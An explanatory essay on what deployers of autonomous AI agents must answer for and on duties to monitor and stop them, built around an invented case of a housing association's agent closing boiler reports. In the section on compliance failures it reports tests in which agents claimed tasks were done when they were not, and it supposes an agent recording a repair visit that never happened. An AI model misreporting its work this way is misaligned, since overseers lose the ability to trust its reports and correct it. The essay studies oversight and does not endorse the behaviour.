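# Answerability and Monitoring Duties of Deployers of Autonomous AI Systems

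## Deployers, autonomous AI systems and what it is to answer for them

A deployer of an AI system is the person or organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority, such as a hospital that uses one to sort patients or a landlord that uses one to handle repairs. The deployer often did not build the system, and if the system works for hours without anyone approving each step, the deployer did not choose its individual actions either. When such a system causes harm, it is unclear what the deployer can be asked to justify. Philosophers have argued over this problem since the early 2000s, mostly under the name "responsibility gap", and the European Union has written duties for deployers into law. Lawyers and philosophers use many of the same terms but do not always mean the same thing by them.

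### The parties

The EU's AI Act, its general regulation on artificial intelligence, provides the legal definitions. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is any person, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority". A provider is a person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. An organisation that builds a system for its own use can be both.

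The EU definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A tenant who has a chatbot draft a complaint is not a deployer under the Act. Someone who lets out a single spare room and has a household assistant answer the lodger's messages is harder to classify. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats this exclusion as one of the boundaries that need careful interpretation, along with how much control over outsourced development turns a customer into a provider. The exclusion determines only who bears the Act's duties as a deployer, so a private person may still be answerable to the lodger.

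An overseer is the person a deployer assigns to watch a system and, where needed, correct or stop it. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (European Commission, *Article 26*). An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions without needing approval for each one. Article 3 of the Act defines 68 terms, but not "overseer" or "AI agent". It comes closest to describing an agent in its definition of an AI system, under which such systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy".

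Some philosophers use "principal" for the person whose goals an agent serves. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) uses the word for a party that delegates tasks or powers to another and then monitors the performance. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) uses it for the party on whose behalf an agent acts. A deployer is often a principal in this sense, but not always. A travel company, for example, may deploy an AI agent that serves its customers' goals. In the usual principal-agent relationship, the agent has to account to the principal. With deployers, the party that delegated the work has to explain itself to people outside the arrangement.

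### An invented case

In this invented case, a housing association (a non-profit landlord) uses an AI agent supplied by a software company. The agent sorts tenants' messages, books repairs and closes reports that it classes as duplicates. Staff do not approve each booking or closure, but the association has assigned an employee to oversee the agent. Over some weeks, several reports of a faulty boiler come in. The agent closes them as duplicates, no engineer visits, and carbon monoxide from the boiler poisons a tenant.

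The association is the deployer and the software company the provider. Nobody at either of them decided to leave the boiler unrepaired.

### Being open to a demand for reasons

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be answerable for it, which means being open in principle to demands to justify it. A person can be answerable even when nobody is in a position to make the demand, as long as the demand would make sense. For Smith, it makes sense only where the thing reflects the person's own judgements about what counts as a reason. Nobody is answerable for their height, because someone asked "Why are you so short?" can offer a cause but not a justification.

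Smith's test covers not only deliberate acts but also many unintentional omissions, and even patterns of awareness, because what people fail to notice often shows what they consider important. In the housing association's case, no employee judged that the boiler could wait, and the closing of any particular report reflects nobody's evaluation. But somebody either decided that closures could take effect without anyone reading them or never considered the question, and it makes sense to ask that person why. On Smith's account, then, much depends on correctly identifying what someone is being asked to answer for.

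Smith also makes the more contentious claim that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith is replying to David Shoemaker (2011), who separates answerability from "attributability" (a trait or attitude belongs to someone's character) and from "accountability" (others may sanction someone for flouting the demands of a relationship). In one of Shoemaker's examples, a husband gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, the husband has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility here, while Smith sees one kind and two very different degrees of seriousness. Smith adds a version in which the wife finally loses her temper about the flowers, and argues that her anger cannot have changed the kind of responsibility the husband bears, because he is the same man doing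 the same thing. This seems right as a reply to the example, but it does not show that sanctioning someone never requires stronger conditions than questioning them, and Smith allows that legal punishment may require stronger conditions.

### Responsible for what, and to whom

Smith says little about who may ask for an answer. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, includes this in his definition of responsibility. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), he also equates responsibility with answerability, and treats it as a three-place relation in which a subject is responsible *for* something *to* some person or body. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, takes the same three-place form from Gary Watson and observes that theorists have paid more attention to who is responsible and for what than to whom they are responsible.

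The places depend on one another and on the social practice in which the question comes up. In Duff's example, a lecturer answers to students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her religious opinions. Duff's later paper *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018) uses the example of a person who fails, for no good reason, to turn up for a drink with a friend. The friend can demand an explanation, but a stranger who demands one may be told that it is none of her business. This entitlement to demand an answer is called standing. The poisoned tenant plainly has standing to ask about the boiler reports, but probably not to ask why the association changed its payroll software, so standing attaches to a person and a subject matter together. What the association can be called to answer for after the event (its retrospective responsibility) also depends on what it was supposed to see to beforehand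 (its prospective responsibility).

Duff deliberately discusses only individuals, and a deployer is usually an organisation. Novelli and colleagues see no obstacle, since they hold that groups and legal persons can both owe an account and receive one. Combining Duff and Smith is still difficult, because if a committee bought the software and nobody on it considered what would happen to closed reports, it is not obvious whose judgement Smith's test should examine.

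### Blame, liability and technical explanation

A person can be answerable for something without deserving blame for it. In Duff's example, someone who damages another person's property inadvertently and without negligence owes the owner an apology, and perhaps an account of what she was doing at the time, but she may deserve no blame. It is harder to say whether a deployer must likewise answer regardless of fault, intention or foresight (strict answerability).

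Liability is legal exposure to punishment or to paying compensation, and a party can be liable without being answerable. An insurer that covers the housing association may have to pay the tenant's compensation, but nobody would ask the insurer to justify the closing of the reports.

Answering for a system is also different from being able to explain how it works. Suppose an engineer at the software company traces the closures to a similarity score that the agent computed between messages. This identifies a cause, as one might identify the causes of someone's height, but it doesn't tell the tenant why the association let such a score decide whether a human would read a report about a gas boiler. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) describes answering for something as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. The association could give its reasons without understanding any of the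 agent's code, and it might still have none to give after someone had explained the code to it in full.

### Justification and excuse

A person called to answer can respond in several ways, which Duff sorts by what the person concedes. Someone who offers a *justification* admits the act but denies that it was wrong in the circumstances. For example, a man may admit that he deliberately damaged a neighbour's property but say that he did so to prevent a greater harm. Someone who offers an *excuse* admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it, for instance because he acted under a threat that nobody could reasonably have expected him to resist. In both cases, the person accepts responsibility and contests only what follows from it. A person accused of burglary who proves that she was elsewhere answers the charge, but she does not answer *for* the burglary, because her alibi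 shows that she did not commit it.

The housing association might offer any of the three. It might try to justify what it did by saying that a flood had put forty households in danger and that it knowingly moved the overseer to that work. It might say that the software showed the closed reports to the overseer as completed visits and that she had no reason to doubt this, which would be an excuse if true. Or it might say that another landlord manages the building, which is the only one of the three replies that would mean the association is not the one that has to answer.

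Words such as "negligent" complicate the scheme because they already imply a judgment of fault. A deployer who justifies its failure to take a normal precaution is, as Duff points out, denying that it was negligent, but it still accepts that it has to explain the failure.

### The responsibility gap

In many accidents the search for a responsible person is merely difficult. The argument from the responsibility gap is that with certain machines there is nobody to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, developed it for autonomous weapons. Put together, their argument runs:

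1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew, or could have foreseen, the relevant facts.
2. The people who make and use learning, self-directing systems lack that control and foresight over particular things the systems do.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So, where such a system causes harm in a way nobody could control or foresee, nobody is responsible.

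Matthias draws the first premise from general theories of responsibility and shows how it fits ordinary machines. An operating manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so whoever switches it on can predict its behavior and accepts responsibility for it by doing so. If a properly used candle burns a house down, its user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't commonly understand candles to be explosive.

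A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it keeps changing after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his firm loses money. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its connection weights, and a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. Agents also act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later. Matthias says less about operators than about designers, but he argues that supervision becomes impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast, and he includes cases in which it is impossible only "for economic reasons".

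That last category matters a great deal for the housing case. The boiler reports were short messages in plain language that any employee could have understood, but the association could not afford to have somebody read all of them, or preferred not to. Such a limit is at least partly the deployer's own choice, so it is a much weaker ground for saying that the deployer lacked control.

Sparrow gives the main defence of the third premise. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for its own reasons, which do not justify the act. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk or could not have predicted the machine's choices, and that it becomes unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible once the machine really chooses its own targets. The machine is not responsible either, in his view, because a responsible agent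 must be a fit object of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that would move others to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not fully responsible themselves.

Sparrow then argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why they acted. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. A similar argument had already appeared in a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023): "a computer can never be held accountable", so it must never make a management decision.

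Sparrow acknowledges a weakness in his argument about the officer. He thinks an officer who orders the use of a merely unpredictable weapon accepts the risk that it will go astray, as with long-range artillery. Only autonomy in some stronger sense removes the officer's responsibility, and Sparrow concedes that the nature of this stronger sense remains somewhat mysterious. An agent that misclassifies boiler reports looks much more like a stray shell than like a weapon with that kind of autonomy.

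### Where the replies part company

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), sort the replies into three families. Some philosophers deny the second premise, arguing that the people involved do, on close inspection, meet the usual conditions. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* roughly fits this group. Sparrow examines the candidates one at a time and finds that each lacks enough control, whereas Schulzke looks for responsibility across the whole military chain of command.

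Others deny the first premise and would change the conditions for responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque. Responsibility would then rest on acceptance instead of control.

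On the remaining family of replies, the gap exists but doesn't matter much, because some harms are accidents and the wish to punish someone for them is misguided. These replies conflict only with the premise that Sparrow added. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous systems need not produce a gap, and keeps this reply as a fallback.

Fewer people dispute the third premise. According to Lechterman, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders hold that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But such sanctions do little to give the tenant the reasons they wanted.

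*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also separates the gap from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to say who is responsible for how much. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The boiler case could easily be a problem of this kind, with responsibility shared among whoever configured the agent, whoever bought it and whoever was supposed to be watching. Oimann and Tollon insist that tracing every link from cause to effect would not close a true gap, because it lacks a responsible person rather than information.

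The argument also depends on what "responsible" means. Sparrow means a fit object of praise or blame, and hence of reward or punishment. Matthias begins with two meanings but does not keep them apart. One is being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, and the other is being a fair target of reactions such as resentment. Requiring foresight is plausible for blame but much less so for answerability, where Duff rejects any direct requirement of knowledge. If the housing association could not have foreseen that its agent would close those reports, that may well excuse it. But it can still tell the tenant what it wanted the agent to do, how often it expected the agent to be wrong, and who was meant to look at the closed reports.

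## How a role settles what its holder must answer for

The housing association was responsible for deciding, before any boiler failed, what it wanted from its agent, how many errors it expected and who would look at the closed reports. According to Duff, such prospective responsibilities help determine retrospective ones, which is why English law holds a child's parent, but not the neighbours, responsible for the child's truancy.

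When an AI system does harm, Matthias and Sparrow look for somebody who controlled or could have foreseen the particular act, and they find nobody. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, start from Duff's principle instead. In their example, an AI agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It has a decent local reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full slot or an unfamiliar name, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision. The leader never decided to stop supervising them, and she gave up control over single replies when she delegated the work. But she can say whether she told the agent that supervision mattered and whether she checked its work as closely as the risk called for, and according to Baum and colleagues, she has to answer for both.

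In the housing case, everybody at the association can truthfully deny having closed the boiler reports. They would find it much harder to dismiss the question of whether they did what a landlord who runs such an agent has to do. This question does change the subject, because the responsibility gap concerned the closing itself, which no human did. But the tenant mostly wants to know why no engineer came, and the association's arrangements explain this better than any single closure does.

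### What the role-holder cannot hand over

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this forward-looking kind of responsibility "role-responsibility" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He describes a ship's captain who was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, while he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings in this story, and only the first, concerning the safety of the people on board, describes the captain's role. For Hart, a role is a distinctive place in a social organisation that carries specific duties to look after others or to further the organisation's aims. The storms may have sunk the ship, but preparing for them was part of the captain's job, so blaming them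 does little to excuse him. The association has no better excuse when it says that "the agent closed the report".

Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* that in public institutions this kind of responsibility depends on authority and power rather than on mental and physical capacity. Deployers are often private bodies, but the argument seems to apply to them too, because the EU AI Act defines a deployer by its authority over the system's use. The association can reconfigure the agent or switch it off, whether or not anyone there understands how it works.

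In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) divide role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. They hold that an AI system can have only tasks, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. So the association can give the agent the task of sorting messages, but the duty to keep tenants safe stays with people and institutions.

Robert Goodin explained what staying with them involves in a 1986 article called *Responsibilities*, later a chapter of Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). Duties and responsibilities, on this account, share the form "A ought to see to it that X". If A has a duty, X is a specific action of A's own. If A has a responsibility, X is a result, and A may choose how to reach it. Someone responsible for seeing that the dog is fed may feed it himself or let somebody else do it. The dog may even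 find its own dinner in the neighbours' dustbins, but an owner who never checked whether it was hungry can't claim to have *seen to it* that the dog was fed. For that, Goodin requires at least three things of him:

- He satisfies himself that some process is at work that will bring the result about.
- He checks from time to time that the process is still working as expected.
- He changes or replaces it when it no longer seems likely to succeed.

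Goodin reserves the word "irresponsible" for people who neglect these things, including those who get the result by luck. If the association had run its agent unchecked for a year and no tenant had been harmed, the association would still have been irresponsible for the whole year.

Sometimes the result is that other people act in a certain way, as when a commander must see to it that the troops attack. Goodin calls these "supervisory responsibilities". The blog post *Moral Responsibilities and Duties* gives the example of another captain, who lets the first officer steer but must still make sure the officer steers properly. Likewise, when the association appoints an overseer, her watching is one more process it must check and, if necessary, replace.

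Some responsibilities cannot be handed over even on these terms. Goodin says that a parent who ensures that a child is well fed by giving it up for adoption has failed in or repudiated the responsibility. Public officials can leave the task to others, since nobody expects them to feed the hungry with their own food. A landlord seems more like the official, because tenants rarely care who books the engineer. Goodin also holds that responsibilities, unlike duties, can be partly fulfilled. An association that had somebody read one in ten closed reports would have done part of what it should have done, and the tenant could ask why it read no more.

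### Being able to do what the role requires

Control matters here too, but over the supervision rather than each action. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) draws on Goodin to propose that it is fair to assign someone forward-looking responsibility for a result if they know a workable process for achieving it and can monitor that process and intervene so that it succeeds in normal circumstances. Its example is the director of a public transport company, who must ensure that the company hires qualified drivers and buys and maintains safe vehicles. If a storm then injures passengers, she may still have fully met her responsibility. By the same standard, the association might have done everything its role required even if a tenant came to harm.

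These conditions could reopen the responsibility gap. Suppose the association bought software that keeps no usable record of closed reports. The association could not monitor the agent, so it might argue that holding it responsible for monitoring would be unfair.

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven answers this with the idea of "meta-task responsibility". *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* describes it as a higher-order responsibility to ensure that one can adequately fulfil one's other responsibilities. The idea addresses the problem that users of expert information systems often have limited means of justifying the beliefs they get from those systems. By the time a user has to act on the system's output, it may be too late to check it, so she has to secure the means of checking beforehand. An association that bought software that keeps no usable records would therefore have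 to explain the purchase.

A critic of van den Hoven replies that this kind of dependence on information systems is very common and does not automatically destroy anyone's intellectual or moral autonomy. The critic also disputes the case for assigning these higher-order duties to the people who work with the systems. The duty does look demanding for an employee. The overseer did not choose the software and cannot rewrite it, so she may only be able to complain or refuse the post. The duty is far more plausible for the association, which could have bought another product or none. Baum and colleagues do not use van den Hoven's term, but they similarly conclude that the person responsible should put off using a system if nobody can make it genuinely overseeable.

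### Can a deployer write its own role?

If a role settles what its holder must answer for, a deployer has an incentive to describe its role as narrowly as possible. The association might write in its policy that the agent "handles routine correspondence" and that the association's only job is to pay for the subscription. When the tenant asked about the boiler reports, the association could cite the policy and say that reading them was never its job.

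This would work only if responsibilities came from what people sign or declare, and *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams, 2014) gives two reasons to doubt that they do. People sometimes agree to arrangements that are unfair to them, so agreement alone does not make a responsibility morally binding. And drivers bear a heavy responsibility for other people's safety, whether or not they have consented to it, because driving is dangerous to others. Baum and colleagues likewise hold that a role's obligations come with the position, not from a contract. They judge the instructions someone gives an agent by that person's role, so leaving tenant safety out of the instructions is a failure in the role and does not reduce its obligations.

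Adams's discussion of injuries at work fits the housing case especially well. Employers have to help even workers who hurt themselves through a moment's carelessness. He thinks this is fair because everybody slips up sometimes, and someone whose project makes ordinary slips much more harmful should relieve others of part of that burden. Tenants write vague and repetitive messages. A clerk who receives "heating playing up again" can ring back and ask what is wrong, but an agent that closes apparent duplicates may close the same message, so that no engineer comes. The association introduced that danger, and a narrower job description would not remove it. Adams is mainly discussing help and compensation here, but he also holds that being responsible partly means owing others an account.

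A deployer can, however, reduce how much it must monitor by narrowing what it does. If the association stops the agent from closing anything about heating, the association imposes less risk and so has less to monitor.

This reply raises a problem for the view that roles settle these questions. If the risk creates the duty, it is less clear what the role adds. The role probably adds a division of labour. The software company, the boiler's installer and the association may all contribute to the danger, and without roles each could assume that another was checking. Somebody has to protect the tenants because of the risk, and the roles determine who does which part. Where a party imposes a serious risk and no recognised role covers it, the risk should count for more. Duff's principle allows this, because Duff says people have prospective responsibilities as human beings as well as in roles like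 parent or teacher.

### Unjust and vague roles

Contracts and customs also produce bad roles. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties* discusses the philosopher R. S. Downie's point that a role can itself be judged morally, apart from the person who fills it. On this view, someone who freely becomes a torturer cannot plead that he was only doing his job, because he has to answer for having taken it.

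Unfair roles may still bind, though. In Adams's most extreme example, slave-owners make an enslaved person care for their child. The arrangement is unjust, but the child still needs care, and Adams thinks the carer may have a morally compelling responsibility to protect the child. The duty comes from the child's need, not from any right of the owners to assign it.

The overseer's case is far milder, but the distinction helps there too. Suppose the association tells her to "keep an eye on the agent" on top of a full-time job, and the agent closes hundreds of reports a day. Porter and colleagues suggest that an assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, practically achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. One unachievable role they mention is having to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. The overseer's role falls short on at least clarity, achievability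 and conflict with other duties. If she sees a message about a boiler and a tenant with headaches, she has to act on it, because she knows somebody is in danger. But it would be unfair to ask her to justify missing reports she had no time to open; the association designed the job, so it has to justify that.

Vagueness is harder to deal with. Downie compares roles to musical scores, since some composers write down every nuance and others supply only a bass line and leave the rest to the performer. The role of deploying AI agents is closer to the second kind. Deployers with that much discretion can reasonably be asked how they used it, so the vagueness of their role does not excuse them from answering. But a tenant and a landlord could disagree in good faith about whether somebody should read every closed report or one in ten, and Duff's principle cannot settle the disagreement without a standard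 from law, custom or argument.

### Specification, translation, compliance and inspection

Baum and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which they occur. They use the term anticipatory oversight for the stage before an agent starts, when a person sets its goals, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must call a human. Afterwards she examines what the agent did and revises her instructions. Their account of responsibility covers only a single human principal and leaves institutions for later work. The housing case involves both an association and an employee, so responsibility must also be divided between them. It seems fair that the employee overseeing the agent should answer for the monitoring she had the time, access and authority to do, and that the association should answer for the rest, including whether she had those things.

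In a *specification failure*, the instructions are incomplete or unsuitable. Suppose the association told the agent to close any second report about the same appliance within 14 days, with no exception for gas, and the agent did so. Baum and colleagues would hold the principal, here the association, answerable. The overseer would share responsibility only if she helped write the rule or noticed the problem and kept quiet. If the rule was a default setting, the software company also has something to explain, but the association still has to explain why it kept the setting.

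A *translation failure* occurs when the instructions are adequate but the system cannot interpret them correctly. The association might write that a person must read any report suggesting a danger to health, but the software stores this as a list of words such as "gas" and "leak" and misses a tenant's message that the boiler makes everyone sleepy. Baum and colleagues assign this failure to the provider because it comes from the system's design. That seems right as long as the association had no reason to suspect the problem. If the settings page displayed the word list and the association approved it, this looks more like a specification failure.

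In a *compliance failure*, the system has taken up the instructions but the agent does not follow them. It closes the report anyway, or records a visit that never happened. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported finishing tasks that the underlying system showed were unfinished. Baum and colleagues say the provider must answer here too. But if the agent had already ignored the same instruction in March and the association kept it running until May, the association would have failed to meet Goodin's requirement to replace a process that is no longer working.

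An *inspection failure* means that nobody properly checks what the agent did against the instructions. This is the least tidy of the four, because any of the three parties may be the one to answer:

- The overseer had an hour every Friday to read a short list of closed reports, and she skipped it.
- The association moved her to other work and put nobody in her place.
- The provider's software produced records that no human could read, or displayed closed reports as completed visits.

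Failures can also occur together, and the provider and the deployer may then each owe a full answer for the same harm. The tenant usually can't tell a translation failure from a compliance failure, because the association and the software company hold the settings and records that distinguish them. She can reasonably start with the association, which chose to use the agent on her messages. Even if the provider is at fault, the association still has to account for choosing the product and for how well it supervised the agent.

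### Whether the answer is owed to anyone in particular

On Duff's three-place account, responsibility is always responsibility to somebody. Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, objects that one sense of responsibility involves no such person. In this sense, being responsible is being able to explain oneself by truthfully giving one's reasons. A person can owe somebody the *use* of this ability, but not the ability itself. Gardner thinks he and Duff have little to disagree about, because each can accept the other's sense of the word, and Gardner does not claim that his own has logical priority.

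Gardner and Duff disagree more seriously about why one party owes another an answer. On Gardner's reading, Duff thinks some further relationship has to explain the duty, such as friendship or shared citizenship, so a visitor to a country answers to its courts as a guest. Gardner thinks that often no such relationship is needed. Traffic law binds a tourist and a hidden migrant as much as a citizen, because following it helps them avoid hurting people. He adds that Duff's own case for traffic rules mostly supports this. Duff argues that drivers misjudge risks and that they owe one another some assurance of safety, and both reasons apply to people simply as drivers. Duff also appeals to fellow citizenship, but Gardner doubts that drivers who think themselves above the rules are looking down on the others as *citizens*.

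The dispute makes no difference for the poisoned tenant, because her tenancy connects her to the association. But suppose the fumes also reach a lodger next door who has no connection with it. Duff would need to find a relationship between them, perhaps that of fellow citizens, whereas for Gardner the danger could be enough. The reply to narrowly written roles favours Gardner here. If the association has to guard against harm because its activity endangers people, it would be odd if the lack of a lease meant it did not have to answer to the lodger.

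Gardner's view makes it harder to say who *cannot* demand an answer. He thinks everyone has some reason to care about everyone else's wrongs, but that this reason is usually too weak to give them a right to interfere. Duff thinks a stranger often has no such reason. Baum and colleagues limit the right to demand an answer to the people whose interests the agent's instructions were meant to protect. The association's instructions may never have mentioned the lodger, so this group includes him only if it means the people the instructions *should* have protected.

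## What duties to monitor and to intervene consist of

Anyone entitled to ask about the boiler reports will learn more from specific questions than from a broad one. If the tenant asks whether the housing association was monitoring its agent, the association can say yes, because it appointed an overseer and bought record-keeping software. It will find it harder to answer if she asks what the overseer could see that week, whether anybody looked, and who could have switched the agent off.

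### The parts of the two duties

A monitoring duty requires a deployer to obtain, examine and understand information about what a system is doing. An intervention duty requires the deployer to correct, restrict or stop the system when monitoring shows the need. Together the duties have five parts, and a deployer can fail at any one of them without failing at the others.

| Part | What others may ask | An adequate answer | An inadequate answer |
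|---|---|---|---|
| Having access to the information | Could you see which reports the agent closed, and on what grounds? | "Yes. The screen put each tenant's message beside the report it supposedly repeated, and we tested this before we started." | "The software company has all of that." |
| Looking at it | Did anybody read the closed reports? | "The overseer read a sample every morning. These are the dates and the reports." | "Any member of staff could have opened the page." |
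| Recognising trouble | Would the reader have known a dangerous closure when she saw one? | "She knew the signs of carbon monoxide poisoning, and she caught most of the test messages we planted." | "She has worked here for years." |
| Having the power to stop the system | Could she have stopped it? | "She could suspend all closures herself, and staff would have taken over the messages." | "She could have sent the software company a request." |
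| Using it in time | How long did the agent keep closing reports after she noticed? | "Under an hour. Then we rang every tenant whose heating report it had closed." | "We put it on the agenda for the monthly meeting." |

One missing part can make the others useless. An overseer who reads every closure and spots every dangerous one achieves little if only the software company can switch the AI agent off and its help desk is shut until Monday. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) holds that accountability has to rest with at least one agent who has both decisive control over the outcomes and an informed understanding of them. If the overseer understands the closures but can't stop them, and her manager can stop them but never sees one, neither meets this condition. The condition may be too strict for organisations, because a manager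 who acts at once on the overseer's phone call doesn't need to understand much. But then the association has to show that a call would have got the closures stopped without the manager first asking for a month of figures.

Van den Hoven's point about securing the means of checking beforehand also applies to the means of stopping a system. Mao and colleagues want developers to write oversight into a system's requirements, including where human judgement applies and how people review or override decisions. In their user study, experts rated the documents produced with this method higher than those from an established method on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and higher ratings for documents do not show that anyone oversaw a real system better.

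### Logs and audits

Keeping a log, a record that software writes as it runs, provides access at most, and sometimes not even that. The association's software might have logged every closure to the second without anyone ever reading the log. Baum and colleagues give the example of a system that produces a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read, and they count this as a failure even if every justification is correct. An entry such as "merged 4471 into 4463, similarity 0.91" would not help an overseer who wants to know whether a boiler is leaking fumes.

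An audit is a periodic examination, often by an outsider, of how an arrangement has worked over some period. An audit every January might show that the agent wrongly closes three boiler reports in a hundred, but that finding would come too late to protect a tenant whose boiler poisoned them the previous March. Audits do find patterns that daily monitoring misses. If the agent closes more reports from tenants who write poor English, each closure may look like an understandable slip, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts several months of them. An auditor can also test the monitoring itself by comparing the closures that the overseer passed with what engineers later found in the flats.

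### The work of a supervisor

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied people who supervise automatic machinery, such as remotely operated undersea equipment. According to Baum and colleagues, he gives the supervisor five functions. She plans the task away from the machine, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the machine as it works, intervenes when she has to, and learns from each run how to do better. For the housing association, planning includes deciding which reports the agent may close, and teaching mostly means configuring the agent and writing its instructions. After the first wrong closure, learning might mean dropping the rule about second reports within 14 days.

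The five parts in the table above belong to only two of Sheridan's functions, monitoring and intervening. Baum and colleagues argue that automation makes these two in particular harder, because the more a machine does without help, the less a supervisor can watch it without losing the benefit of the automation. Monitoring is also the function people find hardest to sustain. Baum and colleagues therefore think most of the useful supervision of an AI agent has to happen before it starts and after it finishes.

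Sheridan had in mind machines whose success or failure is usually obvious, such as a mechanical arm that has either turned a valve or not. But nobody can tell whether "heating playing up again" duplicates last week's report without knowing what is happening in the flat. Baum and colleagues find a closer comparison in the work of the management writer Peter Drucker, who describes a manager who delegates by setting goals and limits, leaving the subordinate alone, and judging the results. However, Drucker's manager relies on the subordinate having absorbed the organisation's values through training and conversation, and can ask whether the subordinate sees why a task matters. An AI agent might answer that question very well, but this wouldn't guarantee that the conversation had changed how it sorts messages. The association therefore has to write down things that a new clerk would pick up in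 her first week, such as that gas reports must always be handled immediately.

### Setting the terms in advance

If the overseer had to approve each closure, she would need to read every message and the report it supposedly repeats, so the agent would save her little work. For this reason, Baum and colleagues say that checking each action defeats the purpose of an agent. They also consider watching only the totals too coarse, since average repair times could improve while a boiler goes unrepaired.

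The argument against checking each action depends on how much work the checking takes. If the agent closes 400 reports a day and each takes a minute to read, reading them all takes six hours and forty minutes, roughly one employee's working day. An association might well find this worth paying for, given that the agent also books the engineers. The argument is much stronger for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day, or whose steps make sense only together.

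Their alternative, anticipatory oversight, puts the instructions into what they call a normative agenda, which contains four kinds of material:

- *Purposes*: what the agent is for, and which aim takes priority in a conflict. The association might put tenants' safety ahead of saving engineers' visits.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: what the agent may and may not do. It may book a visit, for example, but not close a report about gas.
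- *Considerations*: values and commitments that guide the agent where no rule settles the case. Tenants often understate problems, so a second message may mean that the fault has got worse.
- *Escalation triggers*: conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person, such as a mention of headaches, an unfamiliar kind of message, low confidence, or an unusual rise in closures.

The agenda only matters if something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list three means: training the agent to respond to the agenda, building limits into its decision process, and placing barriers outside the agent. External barriers seem safest for the boiler reports. If the repairs database requires an employee's password to close a gas report, it matters less whether the agent understands why.

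The work has three phases. In the *specification* phase, the association writes the agenda and may test it on simulated messages. In the *runtime* phase, the agent acts. In the *inspection* phase, people at the association, ideally with some tenants, read what the agent did over a period and revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues expect inspection to reveal commitments that the principal held but never wrote down. For example, the association might discover from a month of closures that it expects a household with a newborn baby to get its heating back first. Inspection also turns up cases in which the agent had to choose between two considerations that the agenda didn't rank, and cases to which the people affected can reasonably object.

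They call the cycle a spiral because each round should improve the agenda, and they allow it to run at several speeds, from a pause within a session to a review after many months. Even a weekly inspection may be too slow for a faulty boiler, so the tenant's safety depends on the boundaries and triggers, which cover only the kinds of danger somebody anticipated. The association can discover other kinds only by reviewing what the agent has already done.

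### How much a random sample lets through

Suppose the association has no special rule for gas and relies on reading a random sample of closed reports. Let *s* be the share of closures that the overseer reviews, *d* the probability that she recognises a harmful closure when she reads one, *h* the number of harmful closures a day, and *L* the number of days between her recognising one and the agent being off. Each harmful closure then has a probability of s × d of setting off the alarm, so on average 1/(s × d) of them occur up to and including the one that does. Another h × L occur while the association gets the agent stopped. The expected total is about:

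1/(s × d) + h × L

If she reviews 2% of closures (s = 0.02) and recognises 80% of the harmful ones she reviews (d = 0.8), and if two harmful closures occur a day (h = 2) and stopping takes two days (L = 2), this is 62.5 + 4, or about 66 harmful closures. Finding the first takes about a month. These are averages, and there is a one in five chance that she misses all of the first hundred harmful closures.

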